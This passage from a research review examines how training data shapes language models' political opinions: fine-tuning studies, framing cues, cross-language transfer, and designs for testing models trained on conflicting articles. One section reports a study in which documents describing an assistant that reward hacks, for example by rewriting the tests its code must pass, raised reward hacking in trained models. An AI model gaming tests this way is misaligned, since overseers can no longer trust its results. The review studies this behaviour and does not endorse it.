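A prompt can also name a persona, such as a progressive politician, and leave the model to infer the stance. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model express a political position without such a label. They divided American politics into five positions: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. On energy, for example, the Progressive-Left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the Left-Wing position is to switch to renewables over a decade.

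The researchers collected statements by 447 politicians and assigned each politician to one of five positions based on the bills they had co-sponsored. They then trained a separate copy of each of three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) for each position. Each copy learned only one position, much like a model in an experimental arm trained on one side.

The test of adoption against mimicry compares three conditions:

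- the original model, with a prompt that names the position
- the fine-tuned model, with no position named
- the fine-tuned model, with the position named

The fine-tuned models showed their positions without a label in the prompt, which suggests that they had learned more than to imitate a label. On the Political Compass, whose scale runs from −10 to 10, the fine-tuned Progressive-Left models scored 7.38 points to the left of the fine-tuned centrist models. The gap was 2.44 points between original models told to take those positions. But neighbouring positions were hard to tell apart. The fine-tuned Progressive-Left and Left-Wing models differed by about 1 point on the economic scale, which was not statistically significant, and naming the position in the prompt did not make them easier to distinguish.

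A second test gives a less clear result, because the advantage of fine-tuning depends on the cut-off used. Paschalides and colleagues asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress and compared their choices with those of real politicians. The paper describes a model as well aligned if its score is within one standard deviation of the average for its position. By that rule, the original models with a label and the fine-tuned models without one are each well aligned in 7 of 15 cases. The paper's table appears to apply a looser standard, which gives 8 cases for the original models and 13 for the fine-tuned ones.

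Removing the label also may not have removed every cue. Each training example began with the same system message, which told the model that it had a strong and unwavering ideology and must never deviate from it. A model could associate its new views with that message. A stricter test would use an ordinary system message, or none.

### Sources and political vocabulary

In the masked-header experiment described earlier, one training setting led the model to tie false facts to their headers. This is the clearest evidence that a model can tie a claim to a source-like cue. For opinions, the nearest evidence comes from vocabulary. Supporters of road pricing might write "congestion charge" where opponents write "driving tax", so a user who types either term unintentionally gives the model a cue.

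In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked finished models about the same policy using terms from opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Every model's answers moved towards the side that uses the term in the question, by 0.16 to 1.55 points on a five-point scale.

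Swapping the term reversed the stance in fewer cases, 16.9 percent of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was 20.9 percent for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The study also used plainly worded questions from national election surveys, which remove the cue about as far as possible. On average, wording and assumptions from the designated "pro" side moved answers 0.74 points from this baseline, while those from the opposing side moved them 0.23 points, so the neutral answers were closer to the opposing side's. Part of the difference may arise because the survey questions were not exact copies of the slanted ones.

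These shifts look like context separation, but sycophancy could also produce them. A model may have learned that texts containing "driving tax" usually oppose the charge, or it may infer that the user opposes it and agree with her. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told the models the user's ideology, their answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, so the models adapt to users. The researchers don't claim to know which part of training causes either effect. One could test for sycophancy by combining the term "driving tax" with a user who says she supports the congestion charge. If the answer still moves towards "against", agreement with the user is an unlikely explanation.

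### Do opinions transfer between languages?

Language could be a very effective cue for choosing between positions, because a model can nearly always identify the language of a prompt. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested 15 multilingual models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match European voters with parties. Only six models, all fairly old now, answered consistently enough when the wording changed to be worth comparing across languages.

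In those six, overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language, though answers differed on some individual issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did. In 2024, Moore and colleagues had also found large models relatively consistent across translations.

A model that gives similar answers in five languages may have one set of opinions that it expresses in every language, or five separate sets that happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the opinions in English only. If the sets are separate, the opinions in the other four languages should not change.

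The researchers took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and used them to train Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. To move a model to the left, they rewarded agreement with the left-leaning statements and disagreement with the right-leaning ones, and they reversed the rewards to move it to the right. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples per direction.

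Both models' opinions shifted in all five languages, and the shifts to the right were larger because both models had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages on any issue. Llama 3.1 showed a significant difference on the welfare state after right-wing training, but no systematic pattern. So for these two models, most of what the training changed was common to all five languages.

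This seems to conflict with the first section's finding that some models' stances on the Aegean islands reversed between Turkish and Greek. The difference might be how well language predicts stance in the training data. Suppose texts on a welfare policy are split evenly between English and German, and 60 percent of the English texts and 65 percent of the German ones favour it. Learning to treat the languages differently lowers the loss by only about 0.001 per verdict. If 95 percent of Turkish texts and 5 percent of Greek ones support the Turkish claim, it lowers the loss by about 0.49. Neither study examined the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

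The manifesto experiment also had no conflict between languages, because all the new training was in English. A stance-conflict version would train one copy of the model on favourable articles in English and hostile ones in German, and a second copy on the reverse. If opinions transfer between languages as strongly as they did in the manifesto experiment, each set of articles would shift the model's answers in both languages, even though keeping the two stances fully separate by language would give a lower loss.

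### How one model can store the same thing twice

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, studied when a model fails to detect that two kinds of text have the same content, a failure they call compartmentalization. Models normally convert text into numbered tokens. They made up to eight copies of the numbering, so the word "apple" might be token 50 in the first copy and token 16,434 in the second. Each text used one copy, or code. The codes had identical grammar and the same kinds of content but no tokens in common.

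Models of up to about 1 billion parameters did something close to learning English separately in each code, instead of treating the codes as equivalent and applying what they learned in one to the others. In one case, a model with 42 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach the same loss with eight codes as with one. If it had learned each code completely separately, it would be expected to take about eight times as many, since each code supplied an eighth of the data.

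Two further experiments help to explain the result:

- When every code started with the same word representations, the cost disappeared. A shared solution was therefore possible, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it.
- When the training data included the same passage in two codes, the models learned to translate almost perfectly and usually still failed to share what they had learned. At about 1 billion parameters with eight codes, sharing improved only when translations made up half of the data.

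The translation result matters for testing because a model might correctly report that outlet A supports the charge and outlet B opposes it, but not use what it learned from one outlet when it continues articles from the other.

In another experiment, researchers generated facts about 15,000 invented people and wrote them in ordinary text as short biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. A model with 35 million parameters recalled 83.8 percent of the facts in biographical form after training only on biographies. After training on both formats, it recalled 18.8 percent, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. When the two formats used separate tokens, biographical recall was 51.5 percent, so the formats had interfered with each other when they shared tokens. The format of a question can therefore accidentally act as a cue, which is a concern for anyone who trains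 a model on articles and then tests it in a chat window.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about how models handle opinions. The models were small and trained from scratch, and the different presentations never disagreed. Storage capacity was also a real constraint, whereas a thousand articles would take up very little of a large model's capacity. Disagreement does add a reason to keep contexts separate, because a single verdict for both outlets would predict one of them badly. But in larger models, the evidence mostly shows that opinions learned in one context spread to others. Training on English manifestos changed answers in Italian, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* found that training on slanted economics questions changed GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice.

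Models may be more likely to keep facts separate by context than opinions. Howe and Wingate cite 2025 research in which frontier models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, failed to recall facts in one language when Wikipedia contained them only in another. A possible explanation is that a fact about one person does little to help predict other text, whereas a general lean to the left or right helps predict stances on hundreds of issues. Training would then more strongly favor representing the lean once and using it everywhere. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

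The researcher can use the manifesto design to test whether the two contexts share any of what her model learned about the charge. She trains the model on another 200 favourable articles from outlet A, which make a new argument, and then asks it questions in outlet B's context. If support for the charge rises there too, the two contexts share at least part of what the model learned.

### Removing, swapping and combining the cues

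Suppose the researcher has trained a model on the 700 articles from A and the 300 from B. She asks whether the city should introduce the charge, varying only the outlet that the prompt names. Three kinds of model would give roughly these levels of support:

| Outlet in the prompt | Context separation | Frequency matching | One side adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 70% | 97% |
| B | 4% | 70% | 97% |
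| Neither | About 70%, if the prompt gives no hint of either outlet | 70% | 97% |

**Removing the cue** shows what the model does by default, but it can't show whether the model separates contexts, because the first two columns may be the same in the bottom row. Support near 70 percent fits a model that treats the question as equally likely to follow any of the 1,000 articles. Support near 97 percent could mean that the bare question resembles outlet A's articles, or that the model has returned to the lean it had before training. The filler-only arm can reveal that earlier lean. If the model hedges, the chat format may be acting as a third context that brings out the assistant's usual reply. She should use several neutral wordings, because any one may resemble an outlet's articles.

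**Swapping the cue** means changing only the outlet's name. If support falls from 97 to 4 percent, the name controls the answer. To compare the effects of name and style, she can take the opening of an article from A, before its verdict, and put B's name on it. The model followed the name if it answers "against" and the style if it answers "for". She should also try a proposition that neither outlet covered, such as higher parking fees. If the answer still changes with the name, the model has learned something about the outlets' general leanings as well as their positions on the charge.

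Putting both cues in one prompt forces the model to choose between them. An evaluator might write that outlets A and B have both covered the charge, ask for a verdict, and then repeat the question with the names in reverse order.

| Answer with both outlets named | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| "For" in both orders, or "against" in both | One cue is stronger, or the model's default has taken over |
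| The side of whichever outlet comes last | The position of the cue in the prompt decides the answer |
| A mixture of "for" and "against" in both orders | Neither cue dominates |
| "A supports it and B opposes it", with no verdict | The model can retrieve both positions at once and knows which outlet holds each |
| A vague hedge that mentions neither position | The model may be avoiding the topic, so the result says little about either cue |

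For the first row, she has to compare the answer with the model's answer when the prompt names neither outlet. If that answer was also "for", the two cues may have cancelled out.

All these tests should ask for the model's own verdict. A model that always supports the charge may still answer "against" when asked "What would outlet B say about the charge?", because that question is about the outlet's position. Asking both questions is useful because it can identify a model that has learned both positions but doesn't choose between them by context. Such a model reports each outlet's position correctly but gives the same verdict of its own whichever outlet the prompt names.

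## From the balance of views in training data to a model's opinions

Researchers who build a stance-conflict dataset choose how many articles take each side, but nobody sets that balance in the web text used to train large models. For the few models with published training data, researchers can still compare the views in the text with the opinions the model expresses.

### Left- and right-leaning text in open corpora

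Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made this comparison for OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three fairly small models whose training data do not overlap. They drew about 500,000 random documents from OLMo's main pretraining corpus and about 200,000 from most of the others. They left out code and mathematics collections and discarded non-English texts. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

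| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
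| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Around 95 percent of the pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but that text was more lopsided.

The true imbalance may be larger, because the two classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, they found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by counting documents from news outlets with a known lean. In RefinedWeb, 86 percent of these came from left-leaning outlets. This check is weaker than it looks because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list lean left, so a corpus that drew equally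 on every outlet would reach 79 percent.

A left or right label doesn't show which policies a document supports, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini label stances on eight policy issues. For each issue, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided the difference by the total of both. RefinedWeb had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, for a score of 0.59. This is equivalent to a mixing ratio of 79 to 21, the measure used for the congestion charge.

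They scored the models from −1 to 1 on the same issues, using the 239 policy statements that Weeber and colleagues also used. Each statement appeared in six versions, including a negated one, and with 12 instructions. The models answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the eight points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88. Five of the pairs came from different training stages of OLMo 3, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia, and the Pythia result was not statistically significant. Giving the three model families equal weight lowers the average to 0.82.

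### What a correlation over eight issues can support

With only eight points, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one.

The way the issues are defined also raises the correlation. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restrictions on migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to score above zero where support is left-wing and below zero where it is right-wing, which alone produces a high correlation. A hypothetical model could take the left-wing side of all eight issues equally strongly, regardless of its training data. Based on the published document counts, its scores would still correlate at 0.91 with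 RefinedWeb's, slightly more than Falcon2's do.

The result is therefore good evidence that the texts and the models lean in the same direction overall, but much weaker evidence that a model leans furthest on the issues where its training texts do. The answers on law and order give slight support to the second claim, because most of the models had hardly any stance there and the documents were fairly evenly divided. A better test would define every issue so that a positive score means left-wing, then recalculate the correlation.

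A high correlation also does not show that models match the frequencies in their data. The correlation would be the same if Falcon2's scores were all half as large as the corpus's, or all a third larger. Testing for frequency matching requires comparing the scores themselves. For example, frequency matching predicts that a model trained on RefinedWeb should score about 0.59 on environmental protection.

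Models are also hard to link to their own corpora because the corpora are so alike. The issue scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon2's correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must therefore lie between 0.84 and 0.91.

Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish cause. Other features of training, such as fine-tuning on an assistant's polite, careful answers, could push a model to the left. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the OLMo 3 base model leaned left before any such training. But a base model's politics might come from how its sources write, or from what they report as fact, rather than from how many documents take each side. To find out, researchers have to change the texts and see whether the model's opinions change.

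### Training a model to match survey answers

The most direct intervention is to train the model on the proportions themselves. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, to give each answer to a survey question a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. The study used 1,506 questions from Pew's surveys. For example, when Pew asked what priority the American government should give to more spending on education, 53.8 percent of respondents called it a top priority, 34 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not happen.

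Jo measured the remaining mismatch by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. After training, the average distance was 0.13 on held-out questions, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Choosing the single best temperature for all questions reduced the original distance only to 0.17, so training did more than make the model less certain.

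Training on one topic also improved the match on other topics, by an amount that depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. This supports the idea that the balance of answers in training can cause a similar balance in a model's answers, including answers to new questions. But each training example already stated the correct proportions, whereas a model trained on 700 favourable and 300 hostile articles has to infer them from a thousand separate arguments.

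### How one-sided training spreads to other topics

The older IdeoINST experiments showed that training on one political topic can shift a model's answers on another, but their training texts were openly about politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used texts that a company might train on without noticing a slant. Its main datasets contain 200 economics questions with answers in dry, academic prose. One question is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses the damage that taxes on capital do to investment, while the left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich.

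GPT-4.1's answers shifted in the same direction as its training data on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The largest shifts were on ideological topics, with smaller ones on everyday matters such as food and holidays. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. A language model scored most of these answers, but the pattern also appeared in forced-choice questions, which needed no judge.

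To see how much of this came from training, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics examples in its prompt. The model imitated them on new economics questions, showing most of the shift that training had caused. On other topics it showed much less of that shift, particularly with right-leaning examples.

The size of the effect varied a great deal:

- Rewriting the same economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot weakened it.
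- Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the average shift.
- In Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, the average left-wing shift was about half as large as in GPT-4.1, and the right-wing shift about a fifth.
- Mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the left-wing shift, which remained significant in all ten categories tested. The right-wing shift remained significant in only two.

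Adding filler to a stance-conflict dataset can weaken the spread of opinions to other topics but doesn't reliably stop it, and may work better against one side's opinions than the other's.

### Why opinions about taxes affect opinions about crime

One explanation is that the model learns what kind of person would write the training answers. Its pretraining data included millions of texts by people whose opinions on tax and crime tend to go together. The model can lower its loss on the economics answers by writing more like a free-market economist, and this also moves its answers about prisons towards what it predicts such a person would write.

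Results from a model trained on musical taste support this explanation over a simple shift along a left–right scale. Its training answers came from a snobbish professor of classical music. After training, its answers were more conservative on transgender people but more left-wing on the environment, a combination more believable in a professor than in a party politician. The researchers still regard the mechanism as unknown.

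Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism inside four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each of IdeoINST's six topics, they trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, between the two copies. About 4 percent of neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Fewer than 1 percent were specific to a topic.

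They then copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original one, and its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic. This is causal evidence that these models use some of the same neurons for different issues, so a lean learned on one issue would likely affect others.

Freezing the general neurons during training preserved the shift on the trained topic but reduced its spread to other topics. The paper reports an average reduction of about 20 percent, although its published figures for Llama 3.1 8B suggest a larger effect. The average on its measure of spread fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a difference of 0.21 but a relative reduction of one third. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spread. Freezing the general neurons still left two-thirds of the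 spread, so they explain only part of it.

Opinions learned in training also spread less to topics further from the training topic, as *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found with liberal and conservative conversations. The type of text affects the spread too. Unlike the conversations, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease changed the models' attitudes only on directly related questions, not on loosely related ones or in other tasks.

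The difference probably arises because a conversation in which a speaker states an opinion shows the model someone who holds it, whereas a document presents claims about the world and may reveal little about its author. If this holds for the congestion charge, training on articles should affect the model's opinions on other topics less than training on question-and-answer pairs would, especially if the articles read like reports. Letters to the editor have a strong personal voice, so their effect might be closer to that of conversations. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied the author's voice while keeping the claims the same.

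### Training texts without political opinions

If models infer an author from a text, the writing style alone might change their opinions. One researcher tested this informally with 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, then rated the political slant of its rewrites. It labelled almost all of them neutral, and slightly more of the rest left-leaning than right-leaning.

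After training on the rewritten passages, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass quiz. Training on a half-and-half mix of rewritten and original passages produced a smaller effect in the same direction. The original passages, in plain Victorian prose, presumably had no strong political associations that could pull the model the other way.

Style is hard to separate from attitude. A text about natural selection can still contain boasting, contempt for opponents and absolute certainty, and a model asked only whether the text leans left or right might call it neutral. The model that did the checking had also written the passage. The experiment shows that a check for political content can miss whatever caused the shift, but it doesn't prove that style alone was responsible.

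Preferences with regional associations have a less orderly effect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. He trained one version on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. He expected the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Before training, he chose nine political questions, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 9.

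Contrary to the prediction, the two versions gave similar answers to most questions, with no clear lean in either direction. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. The main change was a wider spread of answers. The original model put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, including a 9 for supporting gay marriage. The trained versions gave substantial probability to several numbers and sometimes rated gay marriage at 1.

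Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. Some replies defended the rating, while others contradicted it, such as one that called marriage equality a basic human right after a rating of 1. In other cases the model retracted the rating or produced nonsense such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The trained versions' explanations of more ordinary ratings were similarly confused, while the original model nearly always gave a clear reason.

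Two possible explanations have little to do with politics. The training examples all answered a question about personal preference without hesitation, so the model may have learned to give opinions where it used to decline. Or the training may have damaged the model and made it less coherent. Training a third version on favourite colours would help test these explanations, because it would learn to state preferences without regional associations. If its political answers spread out in the same way, the sports teams would be irrelevant.

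Terry's training data contained no opposing views on any political question, but the model's answers were still scattered. Scatter after training on conflicting articles is therefore not enough to show that the conflict caused it.

### What survives later training

An opinion that a model picks up from documents in pretraining only matters to users if it survives the assistant training that follows.

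Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with documents about reward hacking, which means achieving a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests its program is supposed to pass. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated one set of documents describing a world in which the assistant Claude often reward hacks, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

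They trained copies of several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to reward hack:

| Model | Before training | After documents saying Claude reward hacks | After documents saying it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of a series of test models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern did not hold in every model. The first set did not raise the rate in one of the other models, and the second set did not lower it in the smallest.

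In the largest model, the documents saying that Claude never reward hacks also unintentionally raised the share of responses with reasoning about how to maximise reward from 0.5 to 2.2 percent, although reward hacking fell. Some of those documents had argued that serving the user is the best way to earn a high reward, which gave the model practice in thinking about rewards. Articles against a congestion charge could similarly make a model more likely to bring up road pricing while making it less favourable to the charge.

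The researchers then applied several kinds of realistic assistant training to the Haiku models. This almost completely removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite tests. Milder effects often persisted in a much weaker form. For example, models trained on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude still reward hacked slightly more often after every type of assistant training, though some of these differences may be noise. On political questions where the model could flatter a user by agreeing, most types of assistant training left some difference, but supervised fine-tuning on the mix of dialogues used in production left no significant difference.

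The effects survived reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning trains on texts from outside, whereas reinforcement learning works with answers the model produces. If the documents have made a certain kind of answer more common, the model will keep producing it during reinforcement learning unless the reward discourages it. Commercial developers usually apply both methods in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effects than either did alone.

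An effect of training can also persist in a model after it stops showing in the model's behaviour. In another experiment, models reasoned very little about rewards after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then put them in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models did more of it, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about rewards far more often than the others.

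These documents made claims about how an assistant behaves, and no model received both sets, so the experiment doesn't show what later training does to conflicting opinions about policy. It does give the congestion-charge researcher a reason to test her models twice, once after training on the articles and once after assistant training. If the one-sided arms differ by 60 percentage points before assistant training and by 5 afterwards, most of the articles' effect has disappeared from the answers. A consistent result from the mixed arm is then more likely to reflect the assistant training than how the model resolved the conflict.

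### Texts that are balanced on only one question

In the economics experiment, a third version of GPT-4.1 was trained on 200 answers that each weighed several considerations without taking a side. It ended up to the right of the original model. On 85 prompts designed to bring out hard-right views, it scored 0.28 for extreme content, the same as the version trained on right-leaning answers, while the original model scored 0.09. But on neutral questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the balanced version gave no extreme answers, while the right-leaning version gave them 28 percent of the time across eight such questions.

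The balanced answer about the tax base suggests a possible cause. It starts from economic efficiency and then weighs fairness against it. A reader could find it impartial and still recognise the outlook of an economics textbook. The study didn't include a model trained on a mix of 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning answers, so it doesn't show whether openly opposed texts would have had the same effect.

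A congestion-charge dataset can have a similar hidden slant. With 500 articles on each side, it is perfectly balanced on the charge itself, but the two sides bring in different issues to make their case. A count of the other positions that the articles take might look like this:

| Proposition | Articles for | Articles against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should introduce a congestion charge | 500 | 500 | 50% |
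| The city should do more to cut emissions | 320 | 40 | 89% |
| The city should raise more money from residents | 20 | 280 | 7% |

A model that matched all these frequencies would be evenly split on the charge, strongly in favour of cutting emissions and strongly against raising money. It might support a low-emission zone but oppose higher parking fees. A researcher who expects one general attitude to transport policy could score those answers as inconsistent, even though each follows the training texts closely. She can avoid this mistake by having the judge model label every article on a dozen related propositions and publishing the ratio for each alongside the main one.

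Writing both sides in the same academic prose prevents the model from using style to tell them apart, but all 1,000 articles may then push it towards the views of people who write that way. The filler-only arm won't reveal this, because ordinary web pages are written in many styles. To control for this, she needs another arm trained on 1,000 articles in the same style about something harmless, such as the history of bridges. If the model in that arm also becomes more favourable to the charge, the style accounts for at least some of the change in the mixed arm.

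Before training, she can check for a likely shift in the model's opinions by putting five randomly chosen articles in the original model's prompt, asking it the held-out questions, and repeating with other random selections. In the economics experiment, this test usually showed the direction in which training would move the model, but it missed some topics on which training later had a substantial effect. The dataset may therefore be unbalanced even if the test shows no shift.

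## What an inconsistent result can and cannot show

Suppose the researcher trains her model on 500 articles for the congestion charge and 500 against it, and half of its answers then support the charge. Two answers picked at random agree only half the time, the lowest rate possible for a model that always picks a side. Several causes would produce this score. The model may match the frequencies in the articles, or it may support the charge when the prompt names outlet A and oppose it when the prompt names outlet B. It may choose whichever option comes first. It may also have answered this way before training, in which case the articles changed nothing.

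### How much of the disagreement the context explains

An identity from information theory splits the disagreement among a model's answers into two parts:

H(S) = H(S|C) + I(S;C).

S is the stance of an answer, and C is the context in which the model gave it, such as the outlet named in the prompt.

The entropy of the stances, in bits, is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of answers that take stance s. H(S) is 0 when all the answers take the same stance, 0.88 for a 70/30 split between two stances and 1 for an even split.

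H(S|C) is the entropy that remains within contexts. The researcher calculates the entropy for each context and averages the results, weighting each by the number of answers in that context.

I(S;C), the mutual information between stance and context, is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the stance. It is 0 if the stances split the same way in every context.

Three hypothetical models each answer "for" half the time, on prompts where half name outlet A and half name outlet B.

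| Model | "For" after A's name | "For" after B's name | Total disagreement, H(S) | Disagreement within contexts | Explained by context, I(S;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly in every context | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always follows the outlet | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usually follows the outlet | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

This is an illustration, not an established benchmark score. All three models would get the same inconsistency score, so a single score isn't enough.

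The researcher can make the same calculation for the training articles. In the earlier example, outlet A supported the charge in 90 percent of its articles and outlet B in 50 percent, and knowing the outlet lowered the loss by 0.10. That reduction is the mutual information between stance and outlet, measured with natural logarithms, or about 0.15 bits. If a model had learned those articles perfectly, the mutual information between stance and outlet in its answers would also be about 0.15 bits.

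The calculation covers only the contexts that the researcher records. If option order decides every answer but she records only the outlet, the outlet explains 0 bits and the model appears to answer at random. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) dealt with this by varying many features of the test together, including language, instructions, answer format and option order. Eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models took the Political Compass quiz under 300 combinations of these features. Instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected the models' measured political positions.

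A high value of I(S;C) also doesn't show that the model learned anything from the articles. A model that always picks the first option scores a full bit when C is the option order.

Small samples exaggerate the effect of context. Suppose a model chooses between two stances at random, with equal probability, and a researcher asks it ten wordings of the question twice each. About five of the wordings will get the same stance both times, so the wording will seem to explain almost half a bit of information about the stance. She can detect this by shuffling the wording labels among the answers and repeating the calculation, because anything the shuffled labels explain is noise.

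### Five checks in order

To find the cause of an even split, the researcher can start with the checks that need the fewest training runs. Suppose outlet A published 400 of the favourable articles and 100 of the hostile ones, and outlet B published the rest.

**Order and refusals.** She reverses the answer options and counts refusals. Support is 52 percent when "for" comes first and 48 percent when it comes last, and the model refuses 3 percent of the time, so neither explains the split. She should also check whether the refusals cluster in one context. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the other models. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered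 the two models' bias scores, so part of the apparent bias in their analysis came from uneven refusals and premise rejections.

The starting model supported the charge 75 percent of the time, and the filler-only arm did so 74 percent of the time. The articles therefore lowered support by about 25 percentage points.

In the one-sided arms, support is 96 percent after favourable articles and 12 percent after hostile ones, so each set of articles can move the model. Both arms are also fairly consistent, with two random answers agreeing 92 percent of the time in the favourable arm and 79 percent in the hostile arm. This matters because training without opposing texts can also scatter a model's answers, as it did in Terry's sports-team experiment.

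Support is 68 percent after training on a 70/30 mixture and 33 percent after training on a 30/70 mixture. The 35-point difference is close to the 40 points that frequency matching predicts. But a model that separates contexts could produce the same figures when the prompt names no outlet, so the researcher needs another check to distinguish the two explanations.

Support is 79 percent when the prompt names outlet A and 21 percent when it names outlet B. In the shuffled-source arm, it is about 50 percent for both. The outlet accounts for 0.26 bits of the disagreement and leaves 0.74. Each outlet's articles split 80/20, which is 0.72 bits, so the remaining disagreement is close to what the articles would produce.

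She can conclude that the model learned from both sets of articles, associates each outlet with its usual side, and roughly matches the frequencies within each outlet. Other results would have led to different conclusions:

| Check | Invented result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 95% support when "for" comes first, 5% when it comes last | The model is choosing by position, so its answers are no evidence about the articles |
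| Refusals | Half the answers are refusals, and 98% of the rest support the charge | The model alternates between supporting the charge and declining to answer, and rarely changes sides |
| Model before training | The same level of support for every wording as after training | The articles had no visible effect |
| One-sided arms | 54% and 47% support | The articles are too weak to test how the model handles a conflict |
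| Mixing ratio | 50% support after both the 70/30 and the 30/70 mixture | The proportions do not explain the split |
| Mixing ratio | 97% support after 70/30 and 3% after 30/70 | The model adopts the majority side when there is one |
| Cues | 98% support after A's name and 2% after B's | The model separates the positions by outlet |
| Cues | 50% support after both names | The outlet does not explain the split, though another cue might |

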